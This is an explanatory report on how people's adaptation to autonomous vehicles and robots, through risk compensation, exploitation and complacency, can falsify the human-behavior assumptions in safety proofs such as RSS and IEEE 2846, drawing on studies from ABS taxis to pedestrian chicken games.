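# How people's adaptation to autonomous systems undermines the assumptions of safety proofs

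## What does a safety proof assume about the people around the machine?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a drone or a driverless car. Before engineers put one among people, they try to show that it will not hurt anyone, and for some parts of its behavior they can prove this mathematically. Some of a proof's premises describe the machine, such as how hard it brakes. Others, called *environment assumptions*, describe the world outside it, including the people there. But people learn how a machine responds and change what they do around it, which researchers call *behavioral adaptation* when the designers did not intend it. This can make an environment assumption false long after the engineers finished the proof, even while every component still works as designed.

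An automated vehicle (AV), a car that does the whole driving task itself, is traveling at 50 km/h toward a pedestrian on the curb. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it covers about 7 m before the brakes act and 16 m afterward, so it stops within 23 m. This proves that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out 23 m or more ahead of it. If she steps out at 15 m, the car is still doing about 35 km/h when it reaches her. To conclude that the car does not hit pedestrians, the engineers must also assume that pedestrians do not step out closer than 23 m, which depends on pedestrians' habits.

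Published safety models make assumptions about how people will behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a pedestrian who waits at a crosswalk on a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the sidewalk. It may also drive on the assumption that a child hidden behind a parked car will not jump out.

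In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to verify that a delivery robot stops before an oncoming obstacle hits it. The robot brakes when the gap shrinks to the sum of its braking distance, the distance the obstacle can cover at its assumed top speed while the robot brakes, and a buffer. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed top speed, which is 0.2 in their illustration. The robot stops in time if the obstacle's true maximum is 0.15, but brakes too late if it is 0.25.

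### The assume-guarantee contract

Engineers write this dependence down as an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G), where A is what a component needs from its surroundings and G is what it delivers when A holds. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines a valid environment as one that satisfies A, and a valid implementation as one that satisfies "if A then G".

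Their running example is an automated emergency brake. For the software that chooses between moving, slowing and stopping, they assume that the obstacle starts 20 to 30 m away and that the road becomes clear again infinitely often. For a speed limit meant to preserve 1 m of clearance one second ahead, they also assume that the obstacle is never nearer than 1.5 m. If the obstacle is a person, each of these assumptions becomes a claim about how people behave. The least obvious is that the road keeps clearing. Pedestrians who stepped out one after another without end would violate it without anyone getting hurt, and the car would no longer be guaranteed to move again.

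In ordinary logic, "if A then G" is true whenever A is false, whether or not G holds. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) says that the guarantees then hold "ipso facto". *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) uses the same idea to define an implementation as a component that delivers G in every environment that satisfies A, regardless of what it does in other environments. This convention simplifies the algebra, but it also means that a car that hits the pedestrian who stepped out at 15 m has kept its contract, and that the theorem remains true while guaranteeing nothing about her safety.

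In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain that a proof about a model applies to a deployed system only through assumptions. If the model has a property, and the assumptions hold for this machine in this place, then the machine has the property too. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical parts. More than half concerned modeling, such as how the system is abstracted and how far the model is valid. Explicit assumptions about human behavior were among the rarest kinds, each with a share below 6 percent. The survey deliberately left out research on human interaction, so the share across the field is probably higher. Even so, safety was the most common guarantee in these papers, and few of them stated what people had to do for it to hold.

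A proof of "if A then G" cannot show that A is true. Evidence for A belongs in the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case that relies on the proof therefore needs separate support for A for as long as the machine is in service.

### Physical limits, behavioral limits and frequencies

Assumptions about people come in three kinds, and learning does not affect them equally.

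A *physical limit* bounds what a body or a vehicle can do. Nobody runs at 20 m/s, and experience with AVs will not change that. New equipment can change the limit, because a pedestrian on an electric scooter has a different top speed.

A *behavioral limit* is tighter, because it covers only what people will do, out of everything they could do. Behavior within the limit is usually called "reasonably foreseeable." A driver on an empty highway could brake hard for no reason, and a pedestrian could walk into traffic against the light, but designers assume that they won't, or won't beyond some stated degree. These limits rest on law, habit, caution and the expectation of getting hurt, and the last three can change as people learn.

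A *frequency* is how often people do something, such as the number of cut-ins per hour (lane changes that put another vehicle directly in front of the one in question) or the share of pedestrians who cross on red. Learning can change a frequency without any new behavior if more people start doing what a few always did.

A proof that assumed only physical limits on what people can do would hold however people adapted, but it would be almost useless. A pedestrian on the sidewalk can be in the lane within about a second, and a car that had to allow for this would crawl past every pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, in general, a driver who must allow for the extreme worst case cannot drive at all. Practical proofs therefore assume behavioral limits, which people can learn to exceed.

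### The safe distance in RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving technology, called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The simplest one gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the car ahead of it in the same lane:

$$d_{\min} = \max(0,\; D_r - D_f), \qquad D_r = \rho v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

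Here $D_r$ is how far the rear car travels before it stops, and $D_f$ is how far the front car travels while it stops. If $D_r - D_f$ is negative, the safe gap is zero. The rear car starts at speed $v_r$ and the front car at speed $v_f$. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The proof assumes the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$.

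When an AV follows another car, nearly every term in the formula is either a property of the AV or something it can measure. The exception is $b_f$, the hardest that the driver in front will brake. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the AV responds within 0.5 s, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and can always brake at 4 m/s². If the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the safe gap is about 45 m. If it may brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is about 66 m.

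The proof that a car keeping this rule never hits the car in front uses induction over time. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car makes the "proper response" (it limits its acceleration, then brakes), and the formula ensures that this is enough until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduced the result for motion along the lane in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, so the mathematics is not in doubt. But the proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$. If it does, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident." They explain that a designer cannot simply choose a huge value, because with $b_f$ at infinity the AV would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the number.

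The RSS guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers only crashes that the car would *cause*. No model can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a highway can do nothing to stop its neighbors from swerving into it. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if he or she failed to make the proper response. If the pedestrian at the red light walks out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting her. But the car must brake for someone who enters the road at a safe distance, whatever the light shows, and it must swerve or brake to avoid another road user's mistake if it can do so without causing a second crash. The paper also proves that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

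Under such a definition, if pedestrians began to step out at shorter distances, the AV could hit more of them and still be responsible for no crashes.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to settle which assumptions a developer must consider. Its standard IEEE 2846-2022 gives a minimum list of assumptions about other road users for each of a set of common driving scenarios. IEEE (2022), an overview from the January before the standard was published, defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence."

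The assumptions are bounds on motion. When an AV follows another vehicle, the developer must consider a maximum for how hard that vehicle brakes. When the AV is beside another road user, the bounds are on sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, possibly against the signal, they include her speed and how fast she changes direction. Other scenarios cover oncoming traffic and road users hidden by a bus or a hill.

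The standard names the quantities but lets the developer choose their values. The candidate values in a companion literature review differ widely. For jaywalkers at intersections, the review lists a maximum speed of 4.6 m/s from one source and 12.4 m/s from others. The higher figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters alive, in effect a physical limit, while the lower one is how fast pedestrians usually move when they hurry. The review also discusses whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to "jump laterally into the road" without warning, and suggests relying on experience instead, though that experience comes from streets where people drove the cars.

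According to IEEE's working group, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Two later documents extend it. IEEE notes that an amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. A recommended practice, 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing values and updating them "across the temporal evolution of a scenario" (IEEE, 2024). But an encounter on the road lasts seconds, while a population getting used to AVs changes over months or years.

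### Getting the numbers from recorded traffic

Someone still has to put a figure on "reasonably foreseeable". A United Nations regulation of 2021 uses the phrase without one: an automated lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose to define it by frequency. The developer picks a threshold, in events per hour of driving, and then finds the range of behavior that people leave no more often than that:

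$$\mathbb{E}[n]\cdot\bigl(1-\mathbb{P}(x\in[x_L,x_U])\bigr)=\epsilon_F$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of such encounters per hour, $x$ stands for the measurements that describe one encounter, $[x_L, x_U]$ is the range that counts as foreseeable, and $\epsilon_F$ is the threshold.

Their data came from one instrumented car, which 20 experienced drivers took around a 50 km route six times each, for 63 hours in total. In that time the vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, the foreseeable range has to cover 99.51 percent of these events, and braking by the vehicle ahead counts as foreseeable up to 3.01 m/s². With a threshold of 0.01 per hour, the bound moves to 5.41 m/s². For cut-ins, the same change of threshold lowers the smallest foreseeable gap from 3.14 m to 0.90 m. An event that happens once in a hundred hours is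 rarer than a 63-hour recording can show directly, so the stricter bounds depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A second method in the same paper, which fits only the most extreme tenth of the data, gives 2.34 and 3.36 m/s² for braking. (The methods are not strictly comparable, since the first bounds speed along with braking.)

The equation also makes the behavioral limit depend on how often drivers ahead slow down. If they slowed down twice as often, with the same mix of gentle and hard braking, the range would have to cover 99.76 percent of events to meet the same threshold. The limit would then rise even though no driver braked harder.

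*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The paper used the largest observed value as the bound. For pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, the bounds were 8.24 m/s for speed and 6.45 m/s² for acceleration.

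A maximum of this kind is fragile because one sprinting student or one tracking error can set it, and a longer recording can only raise it. The figure a designer adopts also makes a considerable difference to the clearance a pedestrian needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume 2 m/s² for a pedestrian's acceleration and deceleration, with a delay of half a second, and find that someone standing at the roadside needs a clearance of 50 cm. With the Aachen acceleration and everything else unchanged, the clearance is about 3.4 m.

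The bounds for the braking of a vehicle ahead spread just as widely:

| Origin of the bound | Hardest braking assumed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Certad and colleagues, largest value observed | 2.01 |
| de Gelder and Op den Camp, extreme values, 0.1 per hour | 2.34 |
| de Gelder and Op den Camp, full distribution, 0.1 per hour | 3.01 |
| de Gelder and Op den Camp, extreme values, 0.01 per hour | 3.36 |
| de Gelder and Op den Camp, full distribution, 0.01 per hour | 5.41 |
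| German AV regulation, as quoted by IEEE | 10 |

Some of the spread comes from where and how braking was measured. The campus has a speed limit of 50 km/h, and de Gelder and Op den Camp measure average braking over a whole maneuver, which is lower than its peak. The German figure is close to the limit of what tires can deliver on a dry road, so drivers could hardly learn to exceed it. The figures from recorded traffic are below that limit, so drivers could come to brake harder than they did when they were recorded.

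The age of the recordings matters too. The 63-hour dataset predates any wide deployment of AVs, since a 2019 publication describes it. Certad and colleagues give no date for the Aachen footage and mention no AVs in it. Modelers know that such values go out of date. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), which estimates part of its AV safety model from driving data, notes that traffic density, vehicle performance and driving behavior "will evolve over the years".

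Slow drift of that kind would happen with or without AVs, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identify a more specific problem with simulators. A simulator may predict the crash rate of one driving policy very well and still fail for another, because the new policy may confuse human drivers in a way the simulator never modeled. Recorded traffic has the same weakness. It shows how closely people cut in on human drivers, who might be distracted, slow or angry, but not how closely they will cut in on a car they have learned will always brake.

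## Why do people behave differently once a machine makes things safer?

Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns that the car can stop in less space and then leaves only the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes them in a literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, to show how long researchers have known about the problem.

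The usual definition of behavioral adaptation comes from the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990). It doesn't specify why people adapt or whether the result is more dangerous. People can adapt to autonomous systems through risk compensation, exploitation or complacency, and they learn each of these differently.

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity feel safer. People can learn within minutes that a task has become easier or less dangerous, because they get the feedback through their own senses. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) describes a 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman on the *accepted gap*, the distance or time that a road user treats as enough to cross, merge or cut in. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of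 an oncoming one. The experimenters could restrict the acceleration of the drivers' car, and each series of trials began with several standing starts to let drivers get used to the setting. With full acceleration, drivers accepted a gap 0.37 s shorter. The quicker car had added 0.50 s to their physical margin, so after a little practice they used up about three-quarters of the improvement.

*Exploitation* means knowingly taking advantage of a machine that reliably gives way. It depends more on predicting what the machine will do than on feeling safe, and people find out within seconds whether they predicted correctly. They can also learn a trick by watching others use it. How fast a town learns will depend on how often people there meet the machines and how consistently the machines behave. A partial precedent comes from Israel, where green traffic lights blinked for their last two or three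 seconds to warn drivers that they were about to change, and crashes went up. Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to try to beat the red.

*Complacency* means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants. People learn it from uneventful trips in which checking turns up nothing, but this feedback accumulates slowly and is often misleading. If a system needs human intervention once in 1,000 hours on average, about nine in ten people who have used it for 100 hours will never have seen it fail. Vrolix describes a test by Stanton and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap, stopped working behind another vehicle. Four of the 12 drivers hit that vehicle. Poor attention may explain the collisions, but so may the difficulty of taking back control quickly. Drivers can also learn how long they may look away before a reminder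 sounds.

A machine's users may respond to the added safety by taking more risks or paying less attention, but the people who exploit the machine are usually strangers whom its maker never trained or warned.

### Peltzman's partial offset and Wilde's target risk

The economist Sam Peltzman gave risk compensation its best-known form in 1975. In the 1960s, US regulators had begun to require safety equipment such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. In Peltzman's model, drivers weigh the appeal of speed, thrills and recklessness, which he called *driving intensity*, against drawbacks that include the risk of death. Safer cars reduce that risk, so drivers choose to drive more intensely. Suppose that new equipment would cut a driver's risk of death by 20 percent at an unchanged speed. If the driver then speeds up enough to cancel half of that reduction,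 the risk falls by only 10 percent, and pedestrians face a faster car with no new protection.

The theory does not predict the size of the offset, but Peltzman estimated it from US accident figures for 1947 to 1972. He projected death rates forward from the years before regulation and concluded that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that crashes that damaged only property had increased.

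Crandall and Graham made new estimates in 1984, using data up to 1981 and adding variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found some additional deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside the cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper that criticizes the use of risk compensation in debates about HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's results as "since proven to be erroneous."

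Evans objects to the economic model itself. He doubts that drivers spend much time weighing a few seconds saved against the risk of death, and finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. That seems right, but drivers can compensate for risk without making that calculation. The drivers in the crossing experiment only had to notice that the car had more power.

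The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called *risk homeostasis*. In his theory, people compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept and change their behavior until the two match, somewhat as a thermostat regulates temperature. The equipment in the example above would therefore save nobody in the long run, whereas Peltzman's theory allows any result from the full 20 percent down to nothing.

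If Wilde is right, accidents can be reduced for good only by lowering the level of risk people accept. *Safety Incentive Programmes* (Wilde, 2011) describes a German plan that promised professional drivers 350 marks for each half-year they went without causing an accident. Accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades.

The theory is harder to test than it looks because Wilde applies it to accidents per hour on the road. If a better road let everyone drive 25 percent faster at the same risk per hour, accidents per kilometer would fall by 20 percent, which is consistent with the theory. A long decline in deaths per kilometer therefore does not by itself refute it.

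### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

Antilock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance on a slippery road. They did well on test tracks. Evans cites an analysis of German crash data that predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, used anti-lock brakes (ABS) to test Wilde's theory. The theory predicts that ABS should not reduce accidents, because it does not change how much risk a driver will accept. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

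The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than those without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Vrolix reports that their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also braked extremely hard more often. In a further year of records from the same company, the two groups again had similar accident rates, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in some conditions.

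The great strength of this study is that the Munich drivers were randomly assigned their brakes and did not choose them. Drivers who expect to take risks may be the ones who buy safety equipment, which is why Hoy et al. (2023) model the choice to buy it separately from any change in driving. However, finding no significant difference in one fleet is weak evidence that the benefit was exactly zero, since a 10 percent reduction in accidents would be hard to detect in a fleet of that size. Evans thinks the brakes did reduce harm, though by less than expected, because the crashes they seemed to induce were less severe than the ones they prevented. The further year of records does not support this, since severity was the same in both groups. The driving-style findings are more convincing than the accident totals because they show directly what drivers did with the better brakes.

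Sagberg and colleagues (1997) found a similar change in driving when they filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front at 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, which is 15 m closer at 90 km/h. The study also found that drivers compensated less for airbags than for ABS.

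Crash statistics from other countries are harder to interpret. On wet roads in five American states, cars with ABS were 32 percent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts can be explained without any change in drivers' behavior, because a car that stops in less space is harder for an older car behind it to avoid. But on dry roads, cars with ABS were 23 percent more likely to hit a moving vehicle ahead, which better brakes alone cannot explain.

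Farmer and colleagues found in 1997 that American cars with ABS were in fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, but in 24 percent more that killed their own occupants. This is the reverse of what Peltzman reported, and risk compensation may not be the whole explanation. A driver who can still steer while braking hard might avoid a pedestrian but run off the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up a research program to find out why cars with ABS seemed to run off the road more often but collide less with other vehicles. Drivers' ignorance may also play a part. *Antilock braking system effectiveness in prevention of road traffic crashes in Iran* found no difference in overall crash rates and notes that many drivers did not know how to use the brakes.

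### Steering help that made drivers speed

In 2017, Melman, de Winter and Abbink published a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology on how drivers adapt to *haptic* steering guidance, which takes over part of the driving task by applying a gentle force to the steering wheel to help the driver stay in the lane. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) reports that the guidance made driving safer and more comfortable at a fixed speed. When drivers could choose their speed, they sped up, and the benefits disappeared.

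The researchers then reduced the guidance above the speed limit. Drivers settled at around the limit, where they still benefited from the guidance, probably because speeding again took more effort. With constant guidance, they could go faster without finding it harder to stay in the lane, but the reduced version helped them less the further they exceeded the limit. If so, drivers were regulating effort as much as danger. Melman and colleagues note that theories of this kind differ over whether drivers keep risk or task difficulty constant.

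Testing the guidance at one speed would have missed the problem, because the test would have measured the machine's effect as if drivers did not respond to it.

### How much of the benefit do people use up?

Evans describes the size of the response with a single number, $f$:

$$\Delta S_{\text{act}} = (1+f)\,\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$$

Here $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ is the improvement in safety that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behavior, and $\Delta S_{\text{act}}$ is the actual improvement. If $f$ is 0, people have not responded. At −0.5 their response cancels half of the benefit, and at −1 it cancels all of it. Below −1 the measure reduces safety, and above 0 it improves safety more than expected. Risk homeostasis requires $f$ to be −1 for every measure that doesn't change the level of risk people aim for.

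Evans compared 24 changes, some meant to improve safety and some expected to harm it. He usually assigned a range instead of a single value because the data were too uncertain to be more precise, and he found examples in every range.

| Change | What happened | Evans's estimate of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Deaths fell about as much as engineers expected | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Studded tires in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster but kept a larger margin against skidding | Between −1 and 0 |
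| Antilock brakes in Munich | Some types of crash fell and others rose | Between −1 and 0 |
| New traffic signals | The mix of crashes changed but the total did not | −1 |
| Painted crosswalks | Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians per user as at unpainted ones | Below −1 |

In a five-year count, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Part of the gap was due to more people using the painted crosswalks, but the risk per user was still about twice as high there. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful.

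This spread of results counts heavily against risk homeostasis, and Wilde's appeal to risk per hour does not save the theory. Evans reports that deaths per kilometer on one class of American rural road were more than nine times those on urban interstates. Traffic on the interstates would have to move more than nine times as fast for the risk per hour to be equal.

When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, casualties dropped sharply, and accident rates returned to their earlier level within a year. The episode shows that people take more care when they feel at risk, and that the extra care can wear off in that time. Supporters of the theory often cite it, but any theory would predict a return to roughly the old rate once people got used to the change, because driving on the right is not inherently more dangerous than driving on the left.

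Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, report support for Wilde's view from a simulator in which drivers could restore their earlier level of risk. On some behaviors the drivers overcompensated, which is good evidence of a strong response but does not show a return to a target level of risk.

The reviews disagree most about seat belts. Evans cites field studies in which drivers who had to wear belts drove no differently, and suggests that fastening a belt may remind people that they could crash. Vrolix cites a Dutch trial in which people who did not normally wear belts drove faster with one on, and a follow-up in which new wearers also tended to follow more closely. After Britain's belt law of 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. The researchers did not rule out other causes. Vrolix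 also deliberately collects studies that support compensation here, so the number of such studies is a poor guide to how common compensation is. Both reviews could still be partly right, because a measure can give people inside the car nearly its full benefit while slightly increasing the risk to people outside it.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of national records in Israel, found that cars with safety systems got more speeding tickets, but only if they also had parking tickets, which the study treated as a sign that the driver tends to break rules. The systems may not have caused the speeding, since such drivers may choose different cars. If the link does reflect adaptation, a small group of bold drivers could break the limits on behavior that a safety proof assumes, while average behavior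 barely changes.

### When adaptation is likely

People adapt to a safety improvement only if they can notice it. Evans knows of no improvement invisible to road users that measurably changed their behavior, and he counts side-guard beams inside car doors among the invisible ones. Drivers can feel or see better brakes, grip and headlights on every trip. Elvik, whose list of conditions Vrolix reproduces, adds that people are more likely to adapt when the improvement is large and when it prevents crashes instead of making them less harmful. This fits the evidence that drivers adapt, which is stronger for ABS than for airbags, since drivers feel their brakes every day and hardly ever experience an airbag deploying.

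To change their behavior, people also need something to gain and the freedom to pursue it. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, points out that a motive is not enough if drivers cannot act on it. Hedlund, reviewing the field in a 2000 lecture, similarly says that tightly controlled drivers will not compensate, but that most traffic laws leave them plenty of room to do so. Small, frequent penalties seem to deter drivers more than rare, terrible ones. Evans judges that the prospect of a $20 fine holds down speeds more than the risk of death does.

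Another of Elvik's conditions is that people were already being careful because of the hazard the measure removes. If drivers slow down because a road is narrow, they will speed up once it is wider. Similarly, most people are careful around cars because a human driver may not stop.

An AV that always brakes for a cut-in meets nearly all of these conditions. The driver who cuts in immediately sees it slow down, gains a place in the queue and will rarely get a ticket. A pedestrian who steps out in front of it avoids a wait. A human driver might have responded with the horn or an angry gesture, a small, frequent penalty that the AV may not impose. If the AV's maker instead adds a backup brake controller that nobody outside the company can perceive, other road users have little reason to behave differently.

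## Do pedestrians and cyclists take advantage of cars that always yield?

On most streets today, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that AVs will reverse this. An AV is never drunk or distracted and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop, as long as it has room to brake.

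Millard-Ball, a transport planner and economist, treats the crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The table below illustrates the game with payoffs invented for this report. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff and then the car's, both in seconds. For the pedestrian, being hit is as bad as losing ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

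| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −10 | −10,000,000, −1,000,000 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going, or she crosses and the car yields. In both cases, neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The outcome in a given city depends on what people there expect of each other. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of Rome, where residents walk calmly into traffic that makes tourists hesitate and then dash. Where pedestrians normally wait, crossing is riskier, so they have more reason to wait.

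If $p$ is the chance that the car will hit her, $C$ the cost of being hit and $W$ the cost of waiting, the pedestrian should cross when

$$p\,C < W$$

With the payoffs in the table, she should cross only if $p$ is below one in a million. If one driver in 10,000 fails to stop, she loses 1,000 seconds on average by crossing, so she waits. If the car is certain to stop, she loses nothing by crossing and should step out even to save a single second.

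The pedestrian's choice depends on the value of $p$ that she believes. If she doesn't trust AVs, she will wait even in front of a flawless one. Unease can have the same effect, even if she knows the odds. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on verifying games in which players' feelings affect their payoffs, includes a crossing game with a term for how uneasy the pedestrian is about crossing. As that term grows, the stable outcomes in which she might cross disappear one by one, until the only one left is for her to wait.

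Pedestrians could also cross more often without taking advantage of cars that yield. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a pedestrian needs about 2.67 seconds to cross, and her payoff is the time she has to spare. If the car is 4 seconds away, she can cross with 1.33 seconds to spare even if it never brakes. AVs tend to slow down near pedestrians, so they arrive later and more often leave enough time to cross.

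Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slow in dense city centers, where people may prefer to walk or cycle. Cities could respond by fencing off the road and fining jaywalkers, or commuters could keep driving themselves. He told the mapping company HERE that his research is about what could happen.

### The freezing robot problem

If people kept stepping in front of an AV on a busy street, it might hardly move. Roboticists had already encountered a version of this, which they call the *freezing robot problem*. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

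One cause is uncertainty about where people will go. A cautious robot avoids everywhere each person might go, and in a crowd these areas soon cover all the free space. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a perfect forecast of everyone's path would not solve the problem. People in a crowd make room for each other, and a robot that doesn't expect them to make room for it will take a long detour or stay where it is.

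*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses the same name for a different situation, in which people learn that the robot always stops and push in front of it. Trautman's robot can get moving again by counting on people to make room, but that won't help if people have learned that they don't need to make room.

### Sequential Chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models how an AV could negotiate instead of always yielding. Its game, Sequential Chicken, divides the paths of the car and the pedestrian into boxes leading to the point where they cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to go slow (one box) or fast (two boxes). If both end up in the last two boxes together, they crash. The model measures everything in seconds, so it values a crash by how much time a person would give up to avoid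 one.

A computer solves the game backward from the crossing point:

$$U_t(m,n)=\operatorname{Nash}\begin{bmatrix} U_{t+1}(m-1,\,n-1) & U_{t+1}(m-1,\,n-2)\\ U_{t+1}(m-2,\,n-1) & U_{t+1}(m-2,\,n-2)\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are how many boxes the car and the pedestrian have left at turn $t$, and $U_t(m,n)$ is the game's value to each of them then. The four entries are its values after each combination of slow and fast. "Nash" means each one's expected value at the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

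In the solution, both players choose at random, with odds that change as they approach. Far from the crossing point they rarely yield, since the other still has plenty of time to do so. The chance of yielding on each turn rises as they get closer, reaching one half on the last turn when a choice still matters, with both three boxes away. They crash on that turn if both go fast. If both go slow, they end up two boxes away and will crash on the next turn whatever they do. They are safe only if they choose differently, and since they cannot communicate, each can do little better than choose at random with even odds.

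Once one player has yielded and the other hasn't, the other goes first. But the chance that a player has yielded by any given point never quite reaches 100 percent. This gives the pedestrian a reason to back down, but it means the car must accept a small risk of hitting someone. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could make a milder threat by invading the pedestrian's personal space, which people dislike.

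*Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and Markkula, 2018) reported an early laboratory test. In later studies, people played by walking toward each other or in virtual reality. According to Soni and Fox, the model could fit the results each time, but only if people cared less about a collision than they would in real life. But *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, which connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator for 32 pairs of people, found that their behavior did not match the Nash equilibrium and varied a great deal from pair to pair.

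### A trial with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox, at the University of Lincoln in England, were the first to try Sequential Chicken on a real AV with human subjects. Each of 27 participants crossed the path of a small one-seat vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle could go no faster than 0.2 m/s, so it took more than 20 seconds to cover the 4.3 m to the crossing point. Participants had to take small steps, with one foot in each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. A passenger held down a handle and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go.

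The participants yielded much as the model predicted. Hardly anyone had yielded at 4 m from the crossing point, and nearly everyone had by the end if the vehicle had not. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the conflicts, but this is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and farther away after each loss. These adjustments produced many close contests and pushed the result toward an even split.

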